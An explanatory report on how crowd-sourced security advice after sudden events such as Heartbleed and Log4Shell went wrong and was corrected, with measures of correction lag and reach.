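# Rapid crowd-sourced guidance after sudden technology shocks, and how its errors are corrected

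## What is rapid crowd-sourced guidance, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Rapid crowd-sourced guidance is advice that volunteers, companies and officials publish within hours or days of a sudden event, usually before anyone has had time to check it properly. The event may be the disclosure of a software flaw, the outbreak of a new disease or the release of a much stronger AI model.

In a typical case from December 2021, attackers learned to take over computers through Log4Shell, a flaw in the free component Log4j, which thousands of programs use to record their activity. On 10 December, Goers (2021) announced the flaw on behalf of the Log4j project in *CVE-2021-44228* and advised people still running older versions to change one setting. On 14 December, Grabowski (2021) announced in *CVE-2021-45046* that the setting did not protect against a second, related flaw. By then the US government's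 cybersecurity agency had pointed the public to the first announcement.

### Basic terms

A technology shock is a sudden public event, such as a disclosed flaw or a new AI capability, that makes many people need advice at once. COVID-19, though a disease, loosely fits the term because doctors and officials also had to make decisions before the research was ready.

Guidance is advice on what to do, such as "install the new version today", while a finding is a statement about what is true, such as "attackers can run their own code through a Log4j message". Many people who follow guidance never look at the finding behind it, so if the finding is corrected, they may not hear about it. Guidance is crowd-sourced when many people without a shared employer or chain of command write, check or amend it. A manual written by one company's staff is not crowd-sourced, but one person's short message becomes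 crowd-sourced once strangers start correcting it in public.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through it. If a door opens whenever someone slides a plastic card into the frame, the weak lock is the vulnerability and the card trick is the exploit. A patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability, like replacing the lock. A mitigation is a temporary measure, such as a changed setting, that lowers the risk until someone installs the patch, like a chair against the door. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tells organisations in its *Apache Log4j Vulnerability Guidance* to prefer patches, because keeping track of which machines have a mitigation is extra work.

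Some sources define these terms more broadly. *Information Security*, a set of course notes from Brooklyn College, defines a patch as anything that "removes or reduces a vulnerability", which covers mitigations as well as full fixes. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes weak procedures as well as weak software in its definition of a vulnerability.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities, and a single entry is also called "a CVE". Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability has one record, so that specialists can be sure they are discussing the same problem. More than 400 organisations in 40 countries work with the program to issue the numbers. One of them is the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Log4j, so Log4j's own maintainers published the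 first official description of each flaw. Entries usually have a severity score from 0 to 10, and Log4Shell's is 10.

An embargo is an agreed period in which only the people who must fix a flaw know about it. According to the official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), Apache ruled out an embargo for Log4Shell as impractical because so many parties used the software. The maintainers prepared the fix in public. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack, and Apache moved its release up to the next day.

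Before publishing a scientific paper, a journal usually sends it for peer review, in which other specialists read it and advise on whether to publish it. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. In *Open Science Saves Lives*, itself a preprint from August 2020, Besançon, Peiffer-Smadja and colleagues point out that preprints speed up discussion among scientists but come with no guarantee of validity. Peer-reviewed papers also receive very different amounts of checking. Besançon and colleagues cite a median reviewing time of six days for COVID-19 manuscripts between January and late April 2020, and one journal let its editors accept some kinds of COVID-19 article without outside review.

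### Who writes it, and where

Maintainers, the people who keep a piece of software in repair, usually publish the official advice. Log4j's maintainers are volunteers, and they worked on their wording in Apache's public issue tracker, where a contributor proposed turning the mitigation text into a bulleted list to make it easier to read. Outside volunteers join within hours. Marinho (2021), in *Log4j 2.15.0 and previously suggested mitigations may not be enough*, explained the withdrawal in plainer terms on the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site where security analysts post short reports. Members of DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteer researchers, mostly spent 16 hours a day on the problem, according to DIVD's *Update Apache log4j2 remote code execution* (2021). Another researcher worked out why the setting failed in some programs on a personal web page, *You might need more than -Dlog4j2.formatMsgNoLookups*,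 and reported this to the maintainers.

Companies write much of the rest, and many have something to sell. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists a Log4Shell advisory from the software company Splunk on 9 December, a day before the official announcement, and others from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Google by 11 December. The same happened in April 2026 after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with a strong ability to find software flaws. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, released a briefing with three partners and reported that, in one weekend, more than 60 people had contributed to it and more than 250 heads of security had reviewed it. *Build a Mythos-ready Security Program*, from the contributing firm Security Risk Advisors, advertises a service to match the briefing. A commercial interest gives the writer a reason to stress danger,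 though it does not make the advice wrong.

National agencies give the advice authority but rely on the same crowd. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) kept a public list of affected software to which anyone could propose additions, and it counts 273 contributors. CISA linked to an individual researcher's attack-detection rules, noting that because of the urgency it had "not yet validated this content". Readers who trusted the agency could easily miss the note.

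Where people publish affects how easily a stranger can correct them. On an open mailing list such as oss-security, which carried both Log4j announcements, a reply goes to the same subscribers as the original, but nobody can alter a message after sending it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, anyone can propose a change and the owner can accept it, which leaves a dated history. Preprint servers let authors post a new version, while readers post their objections on social media or on PubPeer, a site for comments on papers. Besançon and colleagues complain that people reading a paper therefore do not see those reviews alongside it. Forums are less structured still. Below Marinho's post, a reader asked whether a scanning tool on GitHub was safe to use.

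Much of this traffic is repetition, which readers can mistake for confirmation. The Dutch agency NCSC wrote in *Vulnerability in Apache Log4j patch version 2.15*, dated 15 December 2021, that the first patch had closed the most dangerous hole. It attributed this to Apache and added that it had no information to cast doubt on it. That was an honest description of the evidence, but Apache was the only source and later revised its view. A defender who read the same assurance in several agencies' notices would have learned nothing more than from Apache's own. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the volume of well-meant messages overwhelmed many organisations in the first days.

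### Four kinds of error

Log4Shell alone supplies an example of each kind:

- A false fact: Goers wrote that a newer version of Java, the system Log4j runs on, protected against the attack, and Bechler (2021), in *Re: CVE-2021-44228*, replied that attackers had known ways round it.
- An incomplete fix: the first patch, version 2.15.0, left some less common configurations open, and in the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* the foundation told users to move to 2.16.0.
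- Sound advice with a missing step: a user complained in Apache's *Log4j 2.x mitigations for CVE-45046 is insufficient* that the instructions for deleting one component left out a necessary clean-up of the configuration, and the maintainers closed the complaint as fixed.
- Advice aimed at the wrong priority: Grabowski rated the flaw that remained after the first patch 3.7 out of 10, "moderate", and in Apache Logging Services' *Security* the same project now rates it 9.0, "critical".

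Factual errors are probably the easiest for an outsider to catch, because one person with the right knowledge can contradict them. Bechler, who had studied this family of attacks for years, had posted a fuller reply by the evening of 10 December, with a table of which Java versions were vulnerable to which attack and advice not to rely on a newer Java at all.

An incomplete fix is harder to judge, because it does work for some people. Apache later listed the withdrawn setting among its "discredited" measures. Smiley (2021), a developer of the search software Solr, then asked Log4j's maintainers whether the setting was really useless, since upgrading was a hassle for many users. Goers replied that it still worked for programs that wrote all their log messages in one particular way. So a correction can go too far, and people who believe it may spend time replacing a stopgap that was working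 for them.

Guidance can be wrong because it leaves out a step, even if every instruction in it is correct. People can follow each instruction, see that it worked and have no sign that something remains to be done. Trying the instructions does not reveal the omission, so somebody has to ask what the list should contain.

Guidance that sets the wrong priorities can lead people to do tasks in the wrong order. A reader commented below Marinho's post that the remaining flaw allowed only a denial of service, an attack that stops a program from working, and only in unusual configurations, so defenders could safely finish their current tasks before installing 2.16.0. The comment was reasonable given what Apache had published. The right priorities also depend on the reader. In *Draft review comments* on the Mythos briefing, a critic argued that much of the briefing's advice assumed firms had their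 own security staff, when a great many hire outside providers.

Advice can also become outdated. On 28 December 2021, CISA was urging users to install Log4j 2.17.1, the fourth fixed version in under three weeks. Some of the earlier recommendations had been correct given the evidence at the time, but people who followed one and then stopped checking ended up in much the same position as people who had followed wrong advice.

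### Correction lag and correction reach

One measure for comparing such errors across episodes is correction lag, the time between publishing wrong guidance and publishing its correction. Bechler challenged the false Java claim 66 minutes after Goers made it. For the withdrawn setting, the two official announcements were four days and about seven and a half hours apart.

The start of a correction lag is usually clear, but its end can depend on which correction is counted, since a stranger's objection, a new release and an official withdrawal may come days apart. Apache released version 2.16.0 on 13 December, the day before Grabowski's message went to the mailing list. A correction may also introduce new errors, each with its own lag. Grabowski's message underrated the remaining flaw and misspelled the name of the setting, so anyone searching the message for the correct name would have found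 nothing.

Correction reach is the share of people who saw or followed the wrong version and then received the correction. If 1,000 companies had changed the Log4j setting and 400 of them later learned that it was insufficient, the reach would be 40 percent. A fast correction can still have low reach. Bechler's reply came about as fast as a correction can, but it went only to the subscribers of one mailing list, and the claim it corrected spread far beyond them.

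Reach is much harder to establish than lag, because nobody keeps a list of the people who followed a piece of free advice. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no comprehensive "customer list" for Log4j, and the maintainers, like most makers of free software, did not know who used it. The Board's figure of 28.6 million downloads between August and November 2021 indicates the scale, but one company may account for thousands of downloads. Advice is rarely sent directly to users, though DIVD e-mailed more than 3,500 whose systems looked vulnerable and advised them to install 2.16.0. That count doesn't show how many recipients had relied on the earlier advice or read the e-mail.

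### The choice of episodes

Four episodes have left a public record good enough for these measures: Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL; the COVID-19 preprints of 2020; Log4Shell; and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. In each, a sudden event brought a flood of advice or research that people were ready to act on, and dated documents show who published what and when. The episodes differ in how quickly claims can be tested, since a programmer can often test a claim about software within the hour, whereas a claim about a drug may need a clinical trial. Heartbleed and Log4Shell each involved a single flaw to fix, but the Mythos announcement concerned a new ability to find flaws.

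All four cases are famous, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Advice that was right the first time and errors that nobody noticed don't lead to corrections or official inquiries. Log4j has had several obscure failures recently. Apache Logging Services lists a 2025 flaw in how the software checks the identity of the machine it sends records to. The first repair was incomplete and needed another in version 2.25.4, and a different repair in that version was also incomplete. These errors, with severity scores of 6.3, were the same kind as in December 2021 but drew far less attention.

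Attention probably shortens the lag. Apache credits at least seven people with finding the second Log4j flaw or working out its details, and an ordinary bug seldom has so many experts looking at it in one week. The lag in a famous case is therefore more likely to be a best case than an average. Attention could either increase or reduce reach, since it spreads the correction but has already spread the error.

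The famous cases also cannot supply an error rate. By August 2020, scientists had published more than 80,000 preprints and journal articles on COVID-19, and Besançon and colleagues counted 29 that had been retracted or had received a formal expression of concern, fewer than one in 2,000. This figure does not measure the share of bad papers, because a paper is retracted only after somebody looks closely and an editor or author acts. The same researchers report that a considerable number of flawed studies remained available.

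The harm from wrong advice is the least certain quantity. The Cyber Safety Review Board was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted, but it also found that no authoritative source tracked such attacks. The board had only 90 days, could not reach every sector and heard mainly from organisations in the United States. Nobody knows how many break-ins happened because somebody trusted the first advice, even though Log4Shell is one of the most closely studied software flaws on record.

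## What did the Heartbleed response get right, and which step was missed?

Heartbleed became public on 7 April 2014, and its discoverers gave sound advice: install the fixed software, replace any encryption keys that the flaw could have exposed, cancel the old certificates and only then ask users to change their passwords. The most popular websites installed the fix within two days. But most affected sites did not replace their keys, and most of those that did failed to cancel the old certificate in the following weeks, so anyone who had stolen a key from one of these sites could go on using it.

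### A missing length check

OpenSSL is a free code library that many websites use to encrypt their connections to visitors. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, included Heartbeat, a feature that lets a computer check whether the machine at the other end is still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back.

The flawed versions of OpenSSL never compared a message's stated length with its real length. As Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) explain in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, an attacker could send a single byte and state that it was 65,535 bytes long. The server then sent back that byte and whatever came after it in memory, up to 64 KB. The attacker could not choose which part of memory came back, but could repeat the request any number of times, and OpenSSL did not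 log these messages. The memory could hold visitors' passwords and the server's private key, the secret number a site uses to prove its identity. The patch made OpenSSL ignore any message whose stated length exceeded its real length.

Heartbleed had no easy mitigation, because operators could remove Heartbeat only by rebuilding OpenSSL from source. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues thought this was probably more work than installing the update (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). Public advice therefore centred on the patch, and nobody had to withdraw a popular stopgap, as Log4j's maintainers later did. However, Akamai, which delivers web traffic for many other companies, relied on its own patch. By 15 April it had found a flaw in that patch and was planning to replace all its customers' certificates, according to the web survey company Netcraft (*Revoke the time is nigh*, 2014).

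### Who knew before 7 April

Google fixed its own servers seventeen days before the public announcement. The dates below come from Durumeric and colleagues, except the planned end of the embargo, which comes from a message to the oss-security mailing list by Seifried (2014), of the software company Red Hat.

| Date (2014) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google patches its own servers |
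| 31 March | Cloudflare, which also delivers web traffic for other sites, learns of it privately and patches |
| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, finds the flaw independently |
| 3 April | Codenomicon tells NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, also told privately, patches |
| 6 April | OpenSSL tells several Linux distributions, the groups that package the Linux operating system |
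| 7 April | NCSC-FI tells OpenSSL of Codenomicon's find, OpenSSL releases the patch, and the news spreads |
| 8 April | The first attempts to exploit the flaw appear in network records |
| 9 April | Planned end of the embargo |

The embargo ended early because two groups had found the same flaw within two weeks. Seifried suspected that the OpenSSL team took this as a sign that criminals might have found it too, and so preferred to warn everyone at once. But Jussi Eronen of NCSC-FI told a newspaper that the flaw should have stayed secret longer so that more websites could patch first.

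Some companies got early notice and others did not, with no evident rule. Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* lists Facebook, Akamai and Cloudflare among those warned, and Amazon Web Services, Twitter, Yahoo and Cisco among those not warned. Danen (2014), of Red Hat, wrote that OpenSSL had not told Cloudflare and that it was unclear who had. Red Hat, Debian and a few other distributors had less than a day's notice, and Ubuntu had none. Debian's developers opened a public chat channel on the day of the disclosure and built their updates there while still trying to learn how much an attacker could extract.

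Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called Google selfish for telling its friends about the flaw before it told OpenSSL. Patrick Gray, an Australian security analyst, thought it was reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first, and said that 11 more days made little difference to a flaw that had existed for two years. Traffic records partly support Gray's view. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before the announcement, although the records covered limited periods and the newspaper mentioned one possible earlier case.

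The lack of warning to distributors probably did more damage, since most operators wait for their distributor's update and the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. Distributors did get a few days' notice, with the details available on request, before OpenSSL announced further flaws on 5 June. A specialist who writes as Solar Designer called this "just right" in a message archived by Openwall (2014).

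### The full remedy, in order

A certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to its key. An outside company, a certificate authority, signs it, and browsers accept the site as genuine if it presents a valid certificate and can use the matching private key. To recover from Heartbleed, an operator had to:

1. Patch OpenSSL on every affected machine.
2. Generate a new private key and obtain a new certificate for it.
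3. Revoke the old certificate, which means asking the certificate authority to declare it invalid.
4. Cancel existing logins and ask users to change their passwords.

An operator who replaced the key before patching could lose the new key in the same way as the old one. A password changed before patching could also be stolen, since it passes through the server's memory when its owner types it in. The old certificate had to be revoked as well, because issuing a new one does not make it invalid. Otherwise, a thief with the old key could still pose as the site, for instance on a public Wi-Fi network, and collect the new passwords. The discoverers warned on their website, *The Heartbleed Bug*, that even the complete remedy could not protect encrypted traffic someone had already recorded, which a stolen key could decrypt later unless the site had used a method that prevents this.

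The first step was harder than it sounds, because operators had to find every copy of OpenSSL. In a widely read guide, the security writer Troy Hunt warned that a site running Microsoft's web server, which did not use OpenSSL, could still have a vulnerable machine in front of it handling the encryption. He gave the programming site Stack Overflow as an example. Two people from the site told him it now used a different program for this, though one that also relied on OpenSSL, and he added the correction to the guide.

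Ordinary users could take only the last step, changing their passwords, and they could not see whether a site had finished the earlier ones. The discoverers told them to wait for instructions from each service. The news site Mashable published a list of sites where people should change their passwords, based partly on what companies told it. But Yahoo's services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours after the announcement, so anyone who changed a Yahoo password on the first day could have exposed the new one. The Illawarra Mercury reported that many other large sites patched but told their users nothing about passwords. The advice also gave criminals an opening, and a reader of Schneier on Security's *More on Heartbleed* (2014) predicted a wave of fake e-mails telling people to click a link and reset their password.

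### How many sites followed the advice

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning two days after the announcement, so they had to estimate how many sites had been vulnerable at first. They looked at the sites among the million most visited that offered encrypted connections.

The upper limit is about 55%, because 60% of these sites supported Heartbeat and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. The lower limit, about 24%, is based on earlier survey data on sites supporting two newer encryption standards, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same version as Heartbeat. About 33% of the surveyed sites supported these standards, and 73% of those ran affected software.

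The discoverers' site, *The Heartbleed Bug*, gave a figure of 66%, the combined market share of Apache and nginx, the two best-known web servers that use OpenSSL. It also noted that many large sites escaped because they used older or more conservative equipment. Durumeric and colleagues treat the figure as a guess at the share of vulnerable sites, and probably too high. The exaggeration seems to have done little harm, because operators needed to take the same steps whether a quarter or two-thirds of other sites were vulnerable.

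The largest sites patched quickly. At least 44 of the 100 most visited had been vulnerable, and 22 hours after the announcement only five still were. After 48 hours, 11% of encrypted sites in the top million remained vulnerable. Progress then slowed, and about 3% were still vulnerable after almost two months.

Many sites patched the bug but did not replace their certificates. Durumeric and colleagues followed the sites that were still vulnerable 48 hours after disclosure. Of every 1,000 such sites, roughly 730 patched within a month, but only about 100 replaced their certificate. About 14 of those 100 kept the same key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. About 19 of the 100 revoked the old certificate.

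These were the slowest sites, and careful operators had probably finished before the scanning began. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by looking for every server that had ever been vulnerable. They used weekly scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to April 2014, and inferred past vulnerability from the features a server still supported. When they tested this method on servers known to have been vulnerable, it identified 98% of them.

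Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, operators had not replaced 73% of the 107,712 certificates on servers that had been vulnerable, and had not revoked 87%. Zhang and colleagues then looked at the replacements that Heartbleed had probably caused, excluding certificates that were close to expiry or that the site replaced often anyway. Operators had not revoked the old certificate in 60% of these cases, and had reused the old key in 4.1%. Some of the unrevoked certificates would stay valid until 2020.

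Ignorance of the flaw cannot explain why some operators did not replace their certificates, and the written advice included that step. Durumeric and colleagues think many administrators had only a superficial understanding of certificates. They also compare Heartbleed with a 2008 flaw in Debian's version of OpenSSL that made keys easy to guess, so every affected key was unsafe. After Heartbleed, a key was unsafe only if somebody had attacked the server and found it. Operators patched faster than in 2008 but replaced their certificates more slowly, and the researchers suspect that some skipped the work because they weren't sure their keys had been stolen.

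Revocation was also a nuisance, and its benefit was doubtful. Operators usually had to request it by hand, and Zhang and colleagues saw the number of revocations fall every weekend, even right after the announcement. Most certificate authorities waived their revocation fees, but at least one, StartCom, kept charging. Netcraft pointed out in April that some browsers ignored the published lists of revoked certificates. An administrator who knew this could reasonably have doubted that revocation was worthwhile, although it still protected visitors whose browsers did check.

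### Could an attacker really steal a private key?

The case for replacing certificates depended on whether attackers could use Heartbleed to steal private keys, and for one day Cloudflare gave the wrong answer. The discoverers had reported from the start that they had attacked their own services and stolen the secret keys. On 8 April, Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), a cryptographer's blog post, also listed private keys among the things an attacker could potentially obtain. Cloudflare, which had known of the flaw since 31 March, published its own test results on 11 April in *Answering the Critical Question* (2014). Its engineers had found no private key, and thought that stealing one from most servers running nginx was extremely hard and "likely, impossible".

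Cloudflare's engineers had a good argument that the private key was unlikely to leak. Nginx loads the key as soon as it starts, which puts the key at a low address in memory. Heartbleed returned only data stored at higher addresses than the attacker's message, and in their tests the messages always landed above the key. The engineers also searched gigabytes of leaked memory without finding the key.

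Cloudflare said it could not rule out the theft of private keys and was replacing its customers' certificates as a precaution. It also put a deliberately vulnerable server online and invited anyone to steal its key. The first correct answer came about nine hours later by the company's count, although the clock times in its posts suggest eleven or twelve. *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*, by Cloudflare engineer Sullivan, names the winner as Fedor Indutny, a software engineer who had sent at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of NCSC-FI followed 50 minutes later, after about 100,000 requests.

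Cloudflare had overlooked temporary copies in its argument. The server's key depended on two large prime numbers, and because their product is public, anyone who learns one of them can work out the private key. Whenever OpenSSL used the key, it left a copy of one prime elsewhere in memory until something overwrote it. Most successful contestants cut the leaked memory into pieces of the right size and tested whether any piece was one of the primes. Rubin Xu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, used a mathematical method that needs only part of a prime, and recovered the key from the first 50 leaked blocks. *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*, on the Cambridge security group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that Cloudflare's kind of argument did seem to hold for other stored parts of the key.

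In a later post, Cloudflare explained that its test had failed because the test server was a local machine with little traffic, while the challenge server was busy, and a busy server leaves more of these copies in memory. The company now estimated that a dedicated attacker could take a key within two hours. It advised everyone with an affected server to replace and revoke their certificates, and had done so itself for every certificate it managed, more than 100,000 according to Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited*. Cloudflare had estimated that these revocations would cost $400,000 a month, because the list of revoked certificates that browsers download had grown so much.

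The challenge worked because a single theft was enough to disprove the claim. If all 75 million attacks on the server had failed, the question would have stayed open, as Cloudflare recognised when it said that nobody can prove a negative. Readers might have taken the failures as proof of safety.

The correction lag was therefore under a day, and Cloudflare put the correction at the top of the original post, but it could not correct copies of the claim elsewhere. On 11 April the technology blogger Gruber (2014) quoted Cloudflare's "good news", including its warning that the tests did not prove theft impossible. In the security mailing-list thread *heartbleed OpenSSL bug CVE-2014-0160* (Full Disclosure, 2014), a subscriber shared the link and another reader pointed out the post's qualification that Cloudflare had tested its own modified version of nginx. Cloudflare had also e-mailed its customers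 that it could not reproduce a leak of private keys. The copy in *Message from Cloudfare concerning Heartbleed* (2014) has an added note that two people had reportedly obtained keys, but e-mails already sent could not be updated.

The mistake can explain only a little of the failure to replace certificates. Netcraft was calling for urgent replacement and revocation on 15 April, citing the challenge, but two weeks later operators had yet to replace nearly three-quarters of the affected certificates.

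### A scanner that reported vulnerable servers as safe

Durumeric and colleagues also had to correct an error in their own scans. Their scanner sent each server an empty Heartbeat message, which a patched server ignores and a vulnerable one answers with harmless padding. The scanner recorded every server as "not vulnerable" until a test showed otherwise, so a server whose test timed out was recorded as safe.

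The researchers compared two scans of the whole internet and concluded that the scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. On 1 May, the scanner also tried to fetch each server's home page after the Heartbleed test. A successful fetch proved that the test had finished, so a server could be a false result only if it appeared safe and the fetch failed. The fetch failed for 24% of the servers they compared, and 44% of those appeared safe, so the error was at most 0.24 × 0.44, or about 10.5%. In the scan of 24 April, 6.5% of the servers appeared safe but turned out to be vulnerable a week later. Hardly anyone removes a patch, so those April results were almost certainly wrong.

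The 11% and 3% figures are therefore probably a little low, though the researchers adjusted for the error where they could. They had released the scanner to the public, and they described its bug in a paper presented in November 2014, seven months after the first scan. A user who received a false "safe" result had no reason to look for a correction.

Other tools had worse problems. eWeek's *Heartbleed Saga Continues*, a review of the first month, reports the security firm FireEye's finding that many phone apps that claimed to detect Heartbleed did not work. Some scans crashed a type of Hewlett-Packard device used to manage servers remotely. Operators needed these tools to check their machines, but most had no way to verify that the tools worked.

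### Writing to the operators directly

By late April, publicity was prompting few new patches, so Durumeric and colleagues tried e-mail. Their scan of 24 April had found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They left out devices such as printers and firewalls, whose owners often had no patch to install, and looked up the abuse contacts for the remaining machines' networks. They randomly split about 4,600 of these contacts into two groups, and e-mailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May. The message listed the vulnerable machines on the recipient's network, explained the flaw and linked to a recovery guide for administrators.

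During the nine days between the two mailings, the second group showed what would have happened without an e-mail:

| Contacts with at least one machine patched | E-mailed on 28 April | Not yet e-mailed |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, 47% more contacts had taken action in the group e-mailed first than in the other group, a difference of 12.7 percentage points. Because the groups were divided at random, it is hard to attribute this to anything but the e-mail. After the second mailing the other group caught up, and both levelled off at around 57%.

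The 47% figure is limited because a contact counted as having acted after patching a single machine, even if hundreds on the same network remained vulnerable. More than two in five contacts had not patched even one machine within a couple of weeks of the e-mail. The researchers tracked only patches, so nobody knows whether the e-mails led anyone to revoke a certificate. They also wondered whether the response depended on Heartbleed's fame, in which case an e-mail about an obscure flaw might achieve much less.

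More than three-quarters of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those who didn't reply had patched something after three weeks, so silence did not mean that the message had failed. Of the 59 people who replied personally to the first mailing, 54 were grateful or promised to act, and two questioned whether the scan was legal.

Seventeen operators also answered a short survey. All had already known about Heartbleed and acted on it. When asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, they most often said they did not control those machines directly or their own scans must have missed them. The general advice had reached these operators weeks earlier, and the e-mail added a list of the machines that still needed work. Nine said they had replaced or revoked certificates, two had not, and one had never heard that they should.

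## Why did the first Log4Shell advice have to be replaced?

The first Log4Shell advice had to be replaced because some operators who did exactly what Apache asked on 10 December 2021 were still open to attack. The first patch, version 2.15.0, and the stopgap setting, formatMsgNoLookups, both closed the route attackers were using, but the dangerous feature was still in Log4j and there was another way to reach it. The first Heartbleed advice, by contrast, was sound, but few operators followed all of it.

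### How a log entry could run code

Log4j writes a program's logs, which are running records of events such as failed logins. Its lookup feature replaced any expression written in a special notation in a piece of text with the value it stood for, such as the name of the current user. One kind of lookup used JNDI, a part of Java that fetches items from a directory, which may be on another computer. Those items can include program code, which Java then runs.

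Log4j expanded lookups in the text it was logging as well as in its own configuration. Much of that text comes from strangers, because a website may log whatever a visitor types into the username box. An attacker could type an expression naming a server they controlled, and Log4j would contact the server, download code from it and run it. *Apache Log4j (Java) Remote Code Execution 0-Day Flaw, Log4Shell* (2021), Carnegie Mellon University's notice to its staff, warned that the text could pass through several safe servers before reaching a vulnerable one. Attackers could also use lookups to extract passwords and secret keys without running any code.

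An outside contributor proposed the JNDI lookup in July 2013 and supplied the code, which Log4j's volunteers reviewed and accepted. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that someone with the right security experience could have spotted the danger in a focused review, but the volunteers had no such person available. At a security conference in 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh demonstrated how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code. Apache credits Muñoz, among others, with working out details of the flaw that made the first advice obsolete.

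### Four releases in eighteen days

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported Log4Shell to Apache on 24 November. The maintainers began discussing the repair in public on 29 November and posted a test version on 6 December without warning users. The Board thought it reasonable to guess that the security company behind the picture of a working attack had found the flaw by studying that test version, but could not verify this. It later recommended that maintainers treat any publicly visible repair as a public announcement and publish their advice at the same time.

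The release dates below for 2.16.0 and 2.17.0 come from *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability*, a customer notice from the software company SolarWinds, and the reasons come from Apache.

| December 2021 | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A partly blacked-out picture of a working attack appears, and reports of attacks follow | |
| 10 | Version 2.15.0 | Stops expanding lookups in logged messages by default, and by default lets JNDI contact only the machine Log4j runs on |
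| 13 | Version 2.16.0 | Removes lookups in messages and switches JNDI off by default, because 2.15.0 still expanded some lookups elsewhere (CVE-2021-45046) |
| 14 | Apache announces that the setting does not protect against CVE-2021-45046 | |
| 17 | Version 2.17.0 | Prevents a lookup that refers to itself from crashing the program (CVE-2021-45105) |
| 28 | Version 2.17.1 | Prevents someone who can edit the logging configuration from making Log4j load code through a database connection (CVE-2021-44832) |

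The last two releases fixed much less serious flaws. Apache scored the crash at 5.9 out of 10 and the database flaw at 6.6. An attacker could use the database flaw only after gaining permission to change the program's configuration. Carnegie Mellon told its staff that neither fix was as urgent as the earlier ones, unless they ran a service that had to keep running.

Users of older Java versions had to wait longer for an equivalent release. *Log4Shell Help for Central Publishers* (2021) is a notice from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main repository from which Java programmers download components. Its 28 December entry recommends Log4j 2.17.1 to users of Java 8 and later and describes the equivalents for Java 6 and 7 as close to publication. The 3 January entry reports their release.

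### The gap in the setting

Each line of a log follows a layout, a template that arranges the date, the message and other details. The setting stopped Log4j from expanding lookups in the message but not in the layout, where a programmer could put a lookup to add, for example, the current user's login name to every line. If an attacker entered a malicious expression as a login name, Log4j replaced the layout's lookup with that name, found another lookup inside it and expanded that too.

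Lucy Menon reported this to the maintainers in *JNDI lookups in layout (not message patterns)*, which is issue LOG4J2-3221 in Apache's public tracker. Menon wrote that many users might not know that layout lookups still worked after they had changed the setting or installed 2.15.0. Menon suggested three remedies: keep attacker-supplied text out of layout lookups, stop Log4j from loading the component that performs JNDI lookups, or upgrade to 2.16.0, which Menon had not tested.

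Menon found the gap by comparing Log4j's behaviour with its documentation. The documentation recommended layout lookups for classifying log entries and treated two notations for them as equivalent. On a personal web page, *You might need more than -Dlog4j2.formatMsgNoLookups*, Menon explained that Log4j expanded malicious text inside the longer notation but not the shorter one. A program's exposure therefore depended on which notation its programmers had chosen.

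Apache's first announcement of the problem did not warn the people in most danger. Grabowski described a flaw in 2.15.0 that could crash a program, and added that the setting did not protect against "this specific vulnerability". Someone still running an older version with the setting would reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a crash. Menon pointed out in a comment on the issue that attackers could still use the original flaw to run code in some of those programs, and suggested that Apache amend its advice.

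On the evening of 14 December Tero Marttila, another commenter, posted a fuller analysis on the same issue so that the developers could correct any mistakes. Marttila had reproduced the attack and found that it completely bypassed the setting in affected programs. Deleting the component that performs JNDI lookups still blocked the known ways of running code or leaking information. Apache had recommended this deletion on 10 December as an alternative to the setting, so only operators who had chosen the setting had to start again on 14 December.

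Apache also said the setting didn't cover programs that write log messages by a less common method or use their own code to build messages, so an operator with an ordinary layout could still be vulnerable. It added that there might be other routes of attack it did not know about.

The correction also contained a mistake, which probably alarmed more people than the flaw could harm. Apache's announcement had listed both notations as vulnerable. Marttila could not make the attack work with the shorter one but believed it was far more common, and so advised readers to treat it as unsafe until proved otherwise. Someone whose message Openwall archived on 15 December could not reproduce the attack either. Apache later acknowledged that it had listed the shorter notation incorrectly, then recommended switching to it as protection against the crash that 2.17.0 fixed. Users who had removed that notation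 because of Apache's announcement might now put it back.

The official text also contained smaller errors. A user, Mahesh Kumar Gangula, noticed an extra letter in an instruction for changing the layout, so anyone who copied it would have typed a command that did not exist. The maintainers marked the report as fixed.

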